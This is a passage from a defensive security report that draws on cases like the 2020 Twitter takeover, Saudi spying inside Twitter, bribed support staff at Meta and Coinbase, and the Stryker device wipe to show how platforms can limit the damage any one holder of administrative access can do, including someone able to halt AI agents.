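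The block was probably reasonable given what Twitter knew that evening. It was broad because Twitter had not prepared anything narrower. Twitter could have listed emergency services in advance and agreed with them on a way to confirm by telephone that each still controlled its account. Exempting them without such a check would have been reckless, because a false tornado warning or a false all-clear could do far more harm than a request for bitcoin.

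### What the New York regulator found

The regulator concluded that Twitter lacked adequate access controls, identity management and security monitoring. Twitter had also been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. The regulator blamed the company for adding no significant safeguards after March 2020 to offset the risks of remote work. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator believed Twitter could have stopped the attack either by issuing hardware for the second login step or by requiring a second employee to verify high-level administrative actions.

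The finding about hardware is the strongest, because it follows directly from how the attackers got in. The one about a second employee is weaker. A second employee would have helped only if the attackers had failed to fool or impersonate him too, and by then they had several logins. The vacancy is the weakest evidence. Seven months without a security chief suggests that Twitter gave security a low priority, but the board had been putting off dealing with warnings about staff access for years before the post became vacant. Twitter was already looking for someone when the attack happened, and CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* reports that it hired a former IBM executive afterwards.

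The regulator was also promoting a proposal for a new council that would designate certain social networks as "systemically important", as the United States does with its largest financial institutions, and an expert agency that would supervise them. Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (2020) notes that the regulator measured Twitter's defences against its own cybersecurity regulation, which covers financial firms and not social networks. As evidence that such rules work, the regulator pointed to the cryptocurrency firms it supervises, which had blocked thousands of transactions, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020). This is weak evidence, because the attackers had hijacked some of those firms' own Twitter accounts, so the firms had good reason to act quickly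 whether or not a regulation required it.

### The 2009 intrusions and the order that followed

Outsiders had gained administrative control of Twitter twice before, when the company was much smaller. In January 2009 an attacker ran a program that made thousands of guesses at the login page until it found an employee's administrative password. The password was a common lower-case dictionary word, according to LinuxSecurity's *Twitter Settles FTC Charges That It Failed to Protect User Data*. According to Prince's *Twitter Settles FTC Security Complaint* (2010), the attacker reset numerous users' passwords and published them on a website, and other people used them to send false tweets. One, from Obama's account, offered his more than 150,000 followers $500 in free petrol. In April 2009 another intruder got into an employee's personal email and used what he found there to guess that employee's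 administrative password.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Twitter of deceiving users about how well it protected them. The FTC alleged that the intruders could read private information and send tweets from any account, which is close to what the 2020 attackers could do. Twitter settled in June 2010, and the settlement became final in March 2011. It imposed no fine, but it required Twitter to set up a comprehensive security programme and barred the company for 20 years from misleading consumers about security, according to ZwillGen's *Twitter Settles with the FTC* (2010). The settlement was still in force in July 2020.

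Hunton's *Twitter Settles FTC Data Security Charges* lists precautions that the FTC said Twitter had neglected, including administrative passwords that are hard to guess and that employees don't use anywhere else. Such passwords address the 2009 intrusions well enough, but they would have made no difference in 2020, because an employee who types his password into a fake page gives it away however strong it is. Only the general duty to run a security programme could have covered phishing, and it left most of the detail to Twitter.

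In a complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) accused Twitter of breaking the order. The case was about targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that users had given Twitter for security. It did not settle whether too many employees could access users' accounts.

### Zatko's allegations

Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, a well-known hacker, raised that question again in August 2022. Dorsey had hired him in 2020 after the account takeovers, according to National Law Review's *Twitter Cybersecurity Whistleblower Calls Out Company for Allegedly Deceiving Regulators*, and Twitter had since dismissed him. Zatko alleged that roughly half of Twitter's employees, including all its engineers, had excessive access to the live service and users' data, as KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?* reports. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Federal Regulators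 on Twitter Whistleblower Allegations* described this as the same weakness in internal control that led to the FTC's 2011 complaint.

Twitter called his description "a false narrative". The San Mateo Daily Journal noted that many of his claims were uncorroborated and that his complaint came without supporting documents. He may also have a grievance, since the company dismissed him. His general charge of excessive access fits what other former employees had told reporters two years earlier and Dorsey's own admission of falling behind on restrictions, but neither supports his specific claim about engineers.

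If this claim is true, though, it is more worrying than what the former employees described in 2020. They were talking about support staff using an administrative tool that at least recorded what its users did. An engineer who can change the live service directly may not need the tool at all. Twitter could have cut the number of people with the tool from 1,500 to 50 and still left thousands able to reach the same accounts another way.

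### Prosecutions, and attacks since

Clark, who was 17 at the time of the attack, pleaded guilty in Florida in March 2021 and received three years in prison followed by three years of probation. In June 2023, a US court sentenced Joseph O'Connor, the British man who had agreed to pay $10,000 for an account, to five years in prison. The sentence covered his part in the Twitter attack and other crimes, including stalking and a separate theft of cryptocurrency worth about $794,000.

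The method remained in use after their convictions. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) described a deception campaign that compromised employee and customer accounts at the communications company and also targeted many other firms.

More recent attackers have often posed as an employee calling the help desk for a new password, rather than as the help desk calling an employee. Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks after intruders got in during April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the intruders had impersonated a particular person and had that person's details ready. In the same month Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 Cognizant's staff reset passwords for a caller without checking who he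 was, and it puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage security, and that it had performed those services reasonably. Clorox's allegation is only one side's account, but together with the Marks & Spencer case it leaves little doubt that a stranger can still get into a large company's systems by phone.

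This means that more people control access to a platform's administrative tool than its list of users shows. Anyone who can issue a new login to one of those users can in effect give a caller access to the tool, even without ever having opened it.

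## Holders who are paid or planted

The callers who got into Twitter in 2020 had to deceive its employees. An outsider can also pay a holder, or have an accomplice apply for a job that comes with the tool. Either way, the holder acts for someone else, unlike Duysak, who acted on his own in 2017. This makes the abuse harder to end, because the outsider can pay again, recruit a second holder if the first leaves, and wait until the access is most valuable.

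An insider who works only for himself is easier to stop. In 2022 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, found that an employee had resubmitted other people's reports under a false name to collect the rewards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company cut off the employee's access within 24 hours of a customer's tip. HackerOne's description of the incident mentions no outside buyer, so removing one person was probably enough to end the scheme.

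### Saudi Arabia's contacts inside Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 to expand its use in the Middle East and North Africa, where half of its users were in Saudi Arabia. He handled requests from celebrities and officials who wanted a verification badge or complained of impersonators. According to the lower-court rulings reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), he assessed these requests with a tool called Profile Viewer. It showed him any user's email address, phone number, recent activity and IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

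When prosecutors announced the charges against Abouammo, Techdirt's *Insider Threats* (2019) asked why someone in his job had access to such data at all. The reason given at trial was not very good, because he could only pass requests on to the staff who decided them, and those staff could have checked the phone numbers themselves.

In June 2014 Abouammo gave a tour of Twitter's offices to a group that included Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Binasaker soon asked him to get the prince's account verified. That December, in London, Binasaker gave Abouammo a watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later Abouammo looked up the account in Profile Viewer, and he viewed it again on six more days over the next ten weeks. In February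 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name.

Twitter barred staff from accepting gifts worth more than $100. Abouammo later told the FBI that the watch was "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500, which would still have been five times the limit.

Binasaker kept paying Abouammo after he left Twitter in May 2015. In July, Binasaker sent another $100,000 with an apology for the delay, and Abouammo replied, "Need anything from Twitter?" A third payment of $100,000 followed in January 2016. Before leaving, Abouammo had given Binasaker another contact inside the company by introducing him to Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running. Alzabarah met Binasaker in Washington on 14 May 2015. A week later, on the day before Abouammo left, Alzabarah looked up @mujtahidd.

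Over the next six months Alzabarah viewed the data of more than 6,000 users, an average of more than 30 a day, according to the FBI complaint that Techdirt quotes. His work did not involve individual accounts, but a Twitter security engineer told the FBI that he may have had "grandfathered access", meaning a permission that nobody had withdrawn when the rules changed. The Saudi police had also requested data on at least 33 of these users through Twitter's emergency procedure. It is unclear how many of the users' details Alzabarah passed on.

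Twitter's systems recorded the lookups, but the company does not seem to have acted on them until late 2015, when Western intelligence agencies warned it that Saudi operatives were cultivating Alzabarah. Managers questioned him in December. The complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleges that he left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. He then took a job at a foundation that Binasaker ran for the prince.

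### The verdict, the appeals and the dissidents

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including fraud, money laundering and acting for a foreign government without notifying US authorities. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

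An appeals court upheld all the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one conviction, for a fake invoice he had written while the FBI waited downstairs in his house, but left the others intact. Raymond (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* that the justices objected only to the location of the trial, because he had written the invoice in Seattle and prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco.

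The Department of Justice states as fact that Abouammo gave user information to Saudi officials. The trial judge wrote that there was no direct evidence of this but a significant amount of circumstantial evidence. Abouammo admitted looking at @mujtahidd at Binasaker's urging but denied passing anything on. The two men used WhatsApp, and investigators never recovered their messages. The timing of the lookups and payments makes it likely that Abouammo did pass on information. No jury has heard the evidence about the 6,000 accounts, because Alzabarah has stayed out of reach of the US courts.

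The harm to dissidents is harder still to establish. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained her brother, a Red Cross worker, over an account on which he posted satire about the government. She said that his captors had tortured him with beatings and electric shocks, and that he had since disappeared. Any role Twitter's insiders played in his arrest remains a suspicion, since the authorities could have identified him in some other way.

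Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident, sued Twitter for failing to stop Saudi operatives from accessing his account. He alleged that the kingdom used information from the account to harass him. An appeals court rejected the suit because he filed it too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024), so his allegations remain untested.

### Bribes at Meta and Coinbase

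Criminals buy the same kind of help for much less money. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors within a year for improperly taking over users' accounts (summarised in TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*). Those fired included security guards who worked for a contractor. Some of the workers had allegedly taken thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers to misuse Oops, Meta's account-recovery system. Meta accused one woman of resetting several accounts in exchange for bitcoin, which she denied.

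Oops handled about 22,000 tasks in 2017 and 50,270 in 2020. Meta had intended it for limited use, but ordinary users who lost their accounts had few other ways to reach the company, so middlemen began charging them for an introduction to someone inside. Some of those who paid were presumably the rightful owners, and better customer service would have removed part of the demand. The trade gave corrupt staff some cover, because a reset that a thief had paid for could look much like a favour to a locked-out friend.

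The staff whom criminals bribed at Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, only had to look at customer accounts, not take them over. In May 2025 someone emailed the company, claimed to have its customers' data and demanded $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay. In a regulatory filing quoted by Molly White in her newsletter, Coinbase said the sender had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect data from systems they used in their jobs.

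The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). The bribed workers could not move customers' money themselves, but they supplied data that let criminals pose convincingly as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to transfer their cryptocurrency. The company estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each affected customer.

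A proposed class action by customers describes how the scheme allegedly worked at TaskUs, a Texas company that supplied support staff to Coinbase. According to Fortune, the complaint alleges that an employee in India photographed customer records, sometimes 200 in a day, and that the buyers paid $200 a picture. It also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. Her phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers when TaskUs discovered the thefts.

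These claims come from people suing for damages, and the price is somewhat doubtful because, at $200 a picture, the buyers would have paid $40,000 for one busy day. But the method is easy to believe. Photographing a screen with a phone gets around any block on copying files, and the software records only that a support worker opened a customer's account, which is a routine part of the job.

TaskUs said it had reported the activity to its client, ended the contracts of those involved and was working with the police (Infosecurity Magazine, *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*). In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in India had arrested a former customer service worker (Bloomberg Law, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

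A newer case, at the cryptocurrency trading platform Axiom, rests on one person's allegations. In February 2026, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency crime, accused a senior business development employee of using internal tools to find traders' private wallets. CryptoPotato's *Leaked Call, Private Wallets, $200K Plan* relays his account. In recordings, the employee allegedly said he had started with 10 to 20 wallets and raised the number gradually to avoid suspicion. He also allegedly set rules for other people's lookup requests and discussed helping a newly hired moderator use the tools to make $200,000 quickly.

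Several traders confirmed that the wallet details attributed to them were accurate, which supports the claim that someone leaked data. The evidence that anyone traded on the data is weaker, and ZachXBT said he could not identify clear examples of insider trading without Axiom's logs. If his account is right, the employee was working partly for himself but had also begun to serve other people and bring in a second insider.

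### How criminals advertise for insiders

For a 2026 report, the security company Intel 471 analysed 85 records of insider activity from the criminal underground (Pogorelec, 2026, *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*). In 45 of them, criminals were trying to recruit someone. In another 15, people claimed to have an insider's capabilities, and 12 were advertisements for services that supposedly depended on an insider. The rest included offers of data and access, a recruitment guide and a complaint.

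The terms suggest that these buyers and sellers do not trust each other. Some buyers pay for each action, while others share the proceeds or pay a broker for an introduction. The buyer may place the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the insider delivers. Some recruiters look for people willing to apply for a job at a chosen company and then misuse their access.

Evidence of successful planting is weaker than evidence of bribery. Zatko alleged that foreign governments had placed people on Twitter's payroll, but he has not proved it. In the Saudi case, Binasaker seems to have approached both men after Twitter hired them.

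Help Net Security describes an April 2026 auction of top-level administrative access to an organisation's systems, including its login service. The seller promised an insider available around the clock to verify logins and watch for alerts. If the offer was genuine, the buyer would not have needed a fake login page to get past the second login step, and would have known when the organisation noticed the intrusion.

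A sample of criminal posts shows that there is demand for insiders, but not how many employees accept. Sellers may be lying about having an insider. Successful recruiters may never post, since much of this business takes place in private channels and Binasaker found his first contact on an office tour. The sample also does not reliably show which industries have the most corrupt staff. Transport appeared in 19 of the records and technology in 17, but that may partly reflect which forums Intel 471 watches. The sample does not show growth either. Intel 471 had counted 41 insider-related posts for 2025, 19 of which sought an insider, but it may have gathered the two sets differently.

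### Why outsourced support recurs

Contractors appear repeatedly in these cases, including Duysak, the Twitter staff who looked up celebrities, Meta's guards and Coinbase's support workers. Abouammo and Alzabarah, however, were Twitter employees. Part of the reason contractors appear so often is that support contractors make up a large share of the people who hold administrative tools, so they would do so even if they were no easier to bribe than anyone else.

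Pay probably matters as well. White notes that the bribed Coinbase workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so $200 for one picture would have been about two weeks' wages. In purely financial terms, a bribe is worth taking if it exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the holder would then lose. If a worker on $5,000 expects to lose a year's pay if caught, and thinks the chance of that is one in two, selling 13 pictures would cover the risk. An employee on $150,000 with the same expectations would need to sell 375. The calculation leaves out prison and conscience, but it shows why buyers look for poorly paid holders, since the data is worth the same to them whoever sells it.

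Outsourcing also divides responsibility for supervision. The platform decides what the tool can do, while another company hires and supervises the holder. A TaskUs team leader would have been better placed than anyone at Coinbase to notice a worker photographing her screen. If team leaders took part in the scheme, as the complaint alleges, Coinbase lost its best chance of hearing about it.

Bringing support in-house would close that gap and probably raise the price of a bribe. A government could still bribe holders, because it can afford to pay one man $300,000 and a watch.

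### Why someone might pay for a halt

None of these buyers paid a holder to halt an AI agent, so the motives below are inferences from what they did buy. In the closest precedents in Intel 471's material, criminals looked for transport workers who could hold up shipments and for Meta insiders who could lift bans.

Sabotage is the simplest motive. In the example of Maria, a rival of the supermarket would gain little from stopping agent 4471 on a quiet Tuesday in February, but much more on the last Friday before Christmas, when a few hours without lorries would leave the shelves empty. The rival could pay Maria months ahead and tell her the date later.

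Timing matters more for a halt than for stolen data, because a holder can sell customer records for months before anyone notices, but the owner of a halted agent will eventually find that its work has stopped, and the log will contain the login that stopped it. Maria might get away with it once by calling it a mistake. She would want enough money to make up for losing her job, and the buyer would save her for an occasion that justified the price. Requiring an approver would raise the cost further, although the buyer may be able to recruit a second holder too.

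Extortion looks less promising. The person who demanded $20 million from Coinbase had copies of the data, which the company could not recover by dismissing the bribed workers. Someone who threatens to halt a company's agents has to keep his access, and once he proves he can halt them, the platform can look up the login he used and remove it. The threat would last only if he had several holders working for him or if the platform kept poor records.

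An intruder might have the strongest reason to pay a holder. Companies can use agents to watch for break-ins or suspicious payments, and a thief who is already inside may need such an agent halted for only an hour. He would not care if the company identified the holder the next morning. The April auction included an insider on call to watch for alerts, which suggests that buyers already value this kind of help.

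Someone whose agent is defrauding people could also pay a holder to ignore the complaints, or to restart the agent after a colleague has halted it. A restart would appear in the audit log, but ignoring a complaint would be harder to detect. If Maria left one unread until the evening, it would look as if she had been busy that afternoon.

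## Limiting what any one holder can do

A platform can rarely tell in advance which holder will take a bribe, be fooled by a caller or act on impulse on their last day at work. But it decides what each login can do, which determines how much harm its holder could cause.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, states the principle of least privilege: every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and gives investigators fewer places to look when someone misuses a privilege. NIST's version, which STIG Viewer reprints, also advises organisations to create extra roles and accounts when they cannot keep access narrow otherwise.

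How much access a job requires depends on how closely one examines the job. Maria, the support worker in the invented example, needs to pause agents. She doesn't need to delete them, act on agents that nobody has complained about, pause five hundred in an hour, keep this access while on holiday, or use it from a stranger's laptop. A platform can limit each of these separately.

### Limits on action and target

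The broadest form of administrative access is a command line on a live machine, where the holder can run anything the machine can execute. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues compare it with narrower tools for replacing a web server's settings file. Someone with a command line can also stop the server permanently, start another program in its place or read whatever the server can read. A short script that accepts a settings file, checks it and restarts the server does the same job. A thief who steals the login for the script can still send a bad file, but can't do anything else with the login.

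The equivalent for AI agents is a tool that can pause an agent but can't delete it, read its files or rewrite its instructions. Maria could still stop the supermarket's deliveries with such a tool, but the agent would be intact when somebody restarted it.

A limit on targets keeps holders away from accounts they have no reason to touch. The simplest version is a list of protected accounts, like the one Twitter seems to have kept for national leaders in 2020. Somebody has to decide which accounts to include, and Biden's apparently was not on Twitter's list.

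A more general version, which Barrett and colleagues call structured justification, ties each action to a case. In their account, a support worker who opens a customer's payment details cites a case number, and the software checks that the details belong to the customer who opened that case. Software can't easily check a reason typed in the worker's own words. If Maria had tried to pause agent 4471 because of a fraud report about agent 4417, the tool would have compared the two numbers and blocked the pause, delaying her by a few seconds.

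The check works only if the case behind it is genuine. Twitter's contractors wrote bogus requests for themselves, which shows that a holder must not be able to open the case that authorises his own action. The check also does little when a holder is deceived, because a caller who can pass for the supermarket's head of security can probably open a case in the supermarket's name.

Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, offers a stronger check called Access Approval. When a customer signs up for it, Google's staff normally need that customer's approval before they can open the data it covers. Requiring the owner's approval works well for reading an agent's files or changing its instructions, but not for halting the agent, because the owner of an agent that defrauds people would refuse.

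### Limits on number and time

On 11 March 2026 a group called Handala attacked Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to an unnamed source in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, the attackers took over an administrator's account for Intune, the Microsoft service companies use to manage staff computers and phones. They used it to create a more powerful account and had Intune wipe almost 80,000 devices within hours. Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000.

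The attackers needed no malicious software, because administrators normally use such a tool to wipe lost or stolen laptops. Administrators almost never need to wipe a hundred laptops in an hour, so a cap on the number would rarely have interfered with their work. If each login had been limited to 20 devices an hour, for example, the attackers would have erased 80 in four hours, a thousandth of the reported loss.

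Attackers who can create new accounts can get around a per-account cap by spreading their actions across those accounts, as Stryker's attackers could have done. The platform therefore also needs a cap on the total across all accounts, and tight control over who can create administrators or raise the caps. Microsoft's advice after the attack, quoted in TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, partly covers this by recommending a second approval for device wipes and changes to administrators' roles.

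A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to limit the actions each administrative role can take and the users and devices it can affect. An attacker using a role confined to one office's laptops could not have wiped any others. CISA also recommended phishing-resistant logins and a second approval for wipes. It did not recommend a cap on the number of devices wiped, although the speed of the wipe is a strong argument for one.

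Barrett and colleagues advise building the counter as a separate program that issues a signed permit for each action. If a fault makes the program that carries out the commands repeat them, the counter is unlikely to share that fault. This protects against mistakes as well as attacks, since a badly written script can halt agents as fast as an attacker can.

Caps can also cause failed halts. If thieves hijacked 5,000 agents, a holder limited to 20 halts an hour would need more than ten days to stop them all. The twenty-first halt in an hour should therefore trigger a further check instead of a refusal.

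Time limits reduce the access that people hold but aren't using. Under what Google calls access on demand, engineers who are eligible for a powerful role request membership when they need it, a colleague approves, and the membership typically lasts less than a day. For example, if an engineer needed a power for two hours a week and held it only then, he would be without it for the other 166 hours. Someone who stole his login at a random moment would have about a 1 in 84 chance of finding the power active.

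Someone who steals a holder's account could still request just-in-time access in the holder's name. The control therefore helps only if the request requires something the thief lacks, such as a genuine case number or a colleague's consent. It helps even less against a malicious holder, who can wait for their next shift.

Access should also end as soon as an employee leaves, as Intel 471 recommends, according to Help Net Security. Given what Duysak did on his last afternoon at work, it seems wiser to remove the riskier powers earlier, when the worker gives notice.

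### Limits on device and login

Barrett and colleagues start from the rule that being inside the company's network gives nobody any privilege. The system checks both the user and the device, so a thief can't log in by typing a stolen password into his own laptop, which the company did not issue and does not inspect. Google Cloud requires employees who access customers' data to use a trusted device and a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in or hold near the computer to log in.

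The key defeats the kind of false login page that caught Twitter's employees in 2020. It works roughly like this:

1. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two matching numbers for that site's address. It keeps one secret and gives the site the other.
2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser passes this number to the key, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
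4. The employee touches the key, which uses the secret number for that address to sign the message.
5. The site checks the signature with the number it received at registration.

The browser tells the key the address of the false page. The key has no secret number for that address, so it produces nothing the attackers could pass on to the real site. The attack fails even if the employee completely believes the caller.

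The key doesn't stop a willing insider, who logs in with his own. It also protects only the login. Afterwards the site gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the employee logged in from page to page. Malicious software on his computer can copy the token, and whoever has the copy can often get in without the key. Help Net Security describes criminals selling such tokens bundled with stolen passwords.

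Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* advise customers to make sessions expire at least once a day. This makes a stolen token useless to someone who buys it a week later, but Stryker's attackers needed only hours. Requiring fresh proof for each dangerous command is safer. Barrett and colleagues describe a system in which a risky request goes ahead only if the employee confirms it on his phone, which Google has locked down more tightly than a desktop computer. This protects against an attacker who has broken into many of the company's computers, but not against an insider, who would confirm his own request.

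A convincing caller can exploit the recovery desk, as happened at Marks & Spencer, but employees lose their keys and somebody has to replace them. A platform can give each holder a spare key and require anyone who loses both to appear in person. This is easy with 30 holders but difficult with 1,500 spread over several continents.

The limits differ in which kinds of abuse they affect:

| Limit on | Holder who means harm | Outsider with a stolen login | Honest mistake |
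|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Confines him to the permitted commands | The same | Removes the most damaging slips |
| Target | Works unless he can invent a case | Works unless he can invent a case | Catches a wrong account number |
| Number | Prevents mass damage | Prevents mass damage | Stops a runaway script |
| Time | Weak, since he can wait | Useful if requests need more than the login | Prevents slips outside the granted period |
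| Device and login | None | Strong, except for stolen sessions and recovery | None |

Limits on action, target and number work against all three routes to abuse because they don't depend on knowing who is using the tool or why. A hardware key would not have stopped Duysak or anyone paid by the Saudis or Coinbase's attackers.

### The number of holders

With narrower roles, a platform can also give the dangerous powers to fewer people. The formula for a series of phone calls applies to holders too, where *n* is the number of holders and *p* is each one's chance of being corrupted or deceived in a given year. This report uses 0.1% for *p* as an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable figure.

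| Holders | Chance of at least one case in a year | Average time between cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 year |
| 30 | 3% | About 33 years |

A one-in-a-thousand risk sounds negligible for any individual, and an employer could vet all 1,000 people carefully and still expect a case every year.

The calculation makes two assumptions that probably favour the smaller group. The first is that holders are independent, although a bribed holder may recruit a colleague. The second is that *p* is the same for both groups. Attackers who can no longer choose among 1,000 people will concentrate on the 30, whose names they may find on a networking site. If that made each of the 30 ten times as likely to be compromised, the yearly chance would rise to 26%. Each would have to be about 33 times as vulnerable as a member of the original group to cancel the whole benefit. That seems unlikely, particularly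 as a company can afford to pay, train and equip 30 people better.

A short list limits how many people are on duty. Thirty people who each work 40 hours a week provide about seven at any moment, before holidays and illness. Seven people could probably handle urgent halts on a medium-sized platform, but they couldn't also reset every forgotten password. The workable arrangement leaves ordinary support with the large group and gives the short list only the powers that do serious or irreversible harm.

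### Records that the holder cannot alter

An audit log is of little use if the people it covers can edit it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists several protections, including using write-once storage media, storing the log on a separate physical system, and giving the people who consult it read-only access. The separate system matters most against an attacker like the one who breached Stryker, who made himself an administrator of the company's Microsoft systems and might have been able to delete records stored there.

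Limiting what each holder can do also makes the logs more useful. Barrett and colleagues point out that a narrow tool produces a clear entry for each action, whereas a command-line session may leave only a record that someone opened it. Even a full transcript can be hard to follow, and a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many of the tools that record one.

Someone also has to review the logs. Google Cloud's systems check log entries for known signs of abuse as they arrive and alert a security team separate from the engineers who run the services. For routine review, Barrett and colleagues distinguish between teammates and a central team. Teammates know the work and can notice when a colleague keeps opening things he doesn't need. A central team can connect small oddities across departments that no single department would report, and can plant alarms that few employees know about. A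 platform probably needs both, because teammates may be friends with the abuser or may be in on the scheme, as customers allege of team leaders at Coinbase's contractor.

Logging deters people who expect someone to read the logs and who have a job or a reputation to lose, such as a support worker who is curious about a celebrity. It does little to deter a contractor on his last afternoon at work, and it doesn't deter an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, because the log will show the employee's name. Twitter's logs also didn't stop Alzabarah during his six months of lookups.

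When the abuse consists of reading data, the log can do little more than list the victims. The list is still useful, because a dissident who knows that a government has his phone number can change it and warn his contacts, though a new number won't help him if the police have already arrested him. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about a military plan, which the army can replace once it knows that the enemy has seen it.

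A wrongful halt is different, because staff can restart the agent. The harm depends mainly on how long the halt lasts, and a good alert can shorten that from hours to minutes. The owner is usually the best person to alert. If the platform had told the supermarket at 14:02 that Maria had paused agent 4471 because "owner reports fraud", the supermarket would have known at once that it had reported nothing. A weekly review would have found the entry after three and a half days on average, long after the shelves were empty.

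The alert needs to go through a channel that the thieves don't control. If they have hijacked both the agent and the owner's email account, they will receive the alert and ask for the agent back.

### How Google describes its own practice

Google applies most of these limits to the engineers who maintain its services, according to a description it last updated in June 2024. It calls this No Persons, or NoPe, because it aims to remove direct human access. Engineers work through "safe proxies", programs that carry out a fixed set of commands on their behalf. A harmless command, such as listing how much capacity a service is using, runs immediately. Commands that Google considers risky, including shutting down a service and deleting data, need a colleague's approval. A proxy can also take into account how many commands an engineer has issued recently and whether the stated reason is valid. For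 the most sensitive services, a security team checks every grant of access afterwards.

The company reached this point in stages. It first recorded all command-line sessions centrally, but found that this detected abuse only after it happened and that a careful attacker could evade detection. It then took command-line access away from most staff. This was slow because engineers used the command line to track down faults and learn how the systems worked, and they might need it after a disaster if the more convenient tools weren't running.

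This is Google's description of its own practices, written for customers it wants to reassure. It gives no figures on how often staff abused their access before or after Google introduced the limits, or on how often the limits delayed an urgent repair. Google does acknowledge that some of its services need more time to adopt the controls. The description is good evidence that a very large operator can run this way, but weaker evidence of how much abuse the controls prevent.

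It also applies only partly to Maria's job. An engineer usually needs access because of a fault that colleagues can see on their own screens, while Maria acts on what a stranger told her. A proxy that permits only valid commands won't stop her from issuing a valid one based on a lie.

### When the limits get in the way

The obvious objection to these limits is that they could leave nobody able to act in an emergency. A bad update may break the permission system so that it denies everyone access. Inaccurate data can lock out a single person, for example when a staff list wrongly shows that the engineer on duty left last month.

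A hostile insider can also create the problem deliberately. In 2023 an engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas company, locked its other administrators out of the network, and a demand for $750,000 followed. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison (Topping, 2026, *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*). Reducing the number of administrators does not prevent this, and it gives the insider fewer people to lock out.

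Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule permits it, partly because people notice a mistaken refusal quickly. This is true of powers used every day, but a holder who halts an agent twice a year may discover a mistaken refusal only when thieves are emptying an account. Barrett and colleagues advise organisations to test that each role has enough access to do its work and no more. For halts, this means regular drills in which the person on duty stops a real or test agent.

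Drills won't cover everything, so organisations also keep emergency access, called "break-glass" after fire alarms behind glass. In its catalogue, NIST calls this an audited override and expects each organisation to define in advance the conditions that justify it. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use closely and test it regularly. If the system that checks users and devices is faulty, they would permit it only from "panic rooms", a few locations with extra locks and guards.

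Google lets someone have command-line access to a live machine alone only when the normal system can't let anyone in. It creates special keys for these lockouts in a separate process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Any use of them produces a full transcript. Because such keys don't rely on the ordinary accounts, they might also have helped a company in Messer's position, if the engineer couldn't reach them too.

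Break-glass access is the weakest of these controls, and people will try to use it for things other than emergencies. Staff probably abuse it most often for convenience, because the emergency route is faster than asking for approval. Barrett and colleagues warn that its use can become routine and the reviews a formality. When a team uses it twice a year, everyone wants to know why, but at 20 times a day reviewers face 7,300 entries a year and can easily miss a dishonest one. The remedy is to treat every repeated use as a sign that the ordinary tool lacks a command it needs, and to add that command.

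Someone who wants emergency access can invent or cause an emergency. A caller may tell Maria that there is no time for the usual checks, as a genuine victim would. An attacker who is already inside might cause a real outage to make staff take out the emergency keys on a computer he controls. The later review will show what happened in both cases, but only after the attacker has got what he wanted.

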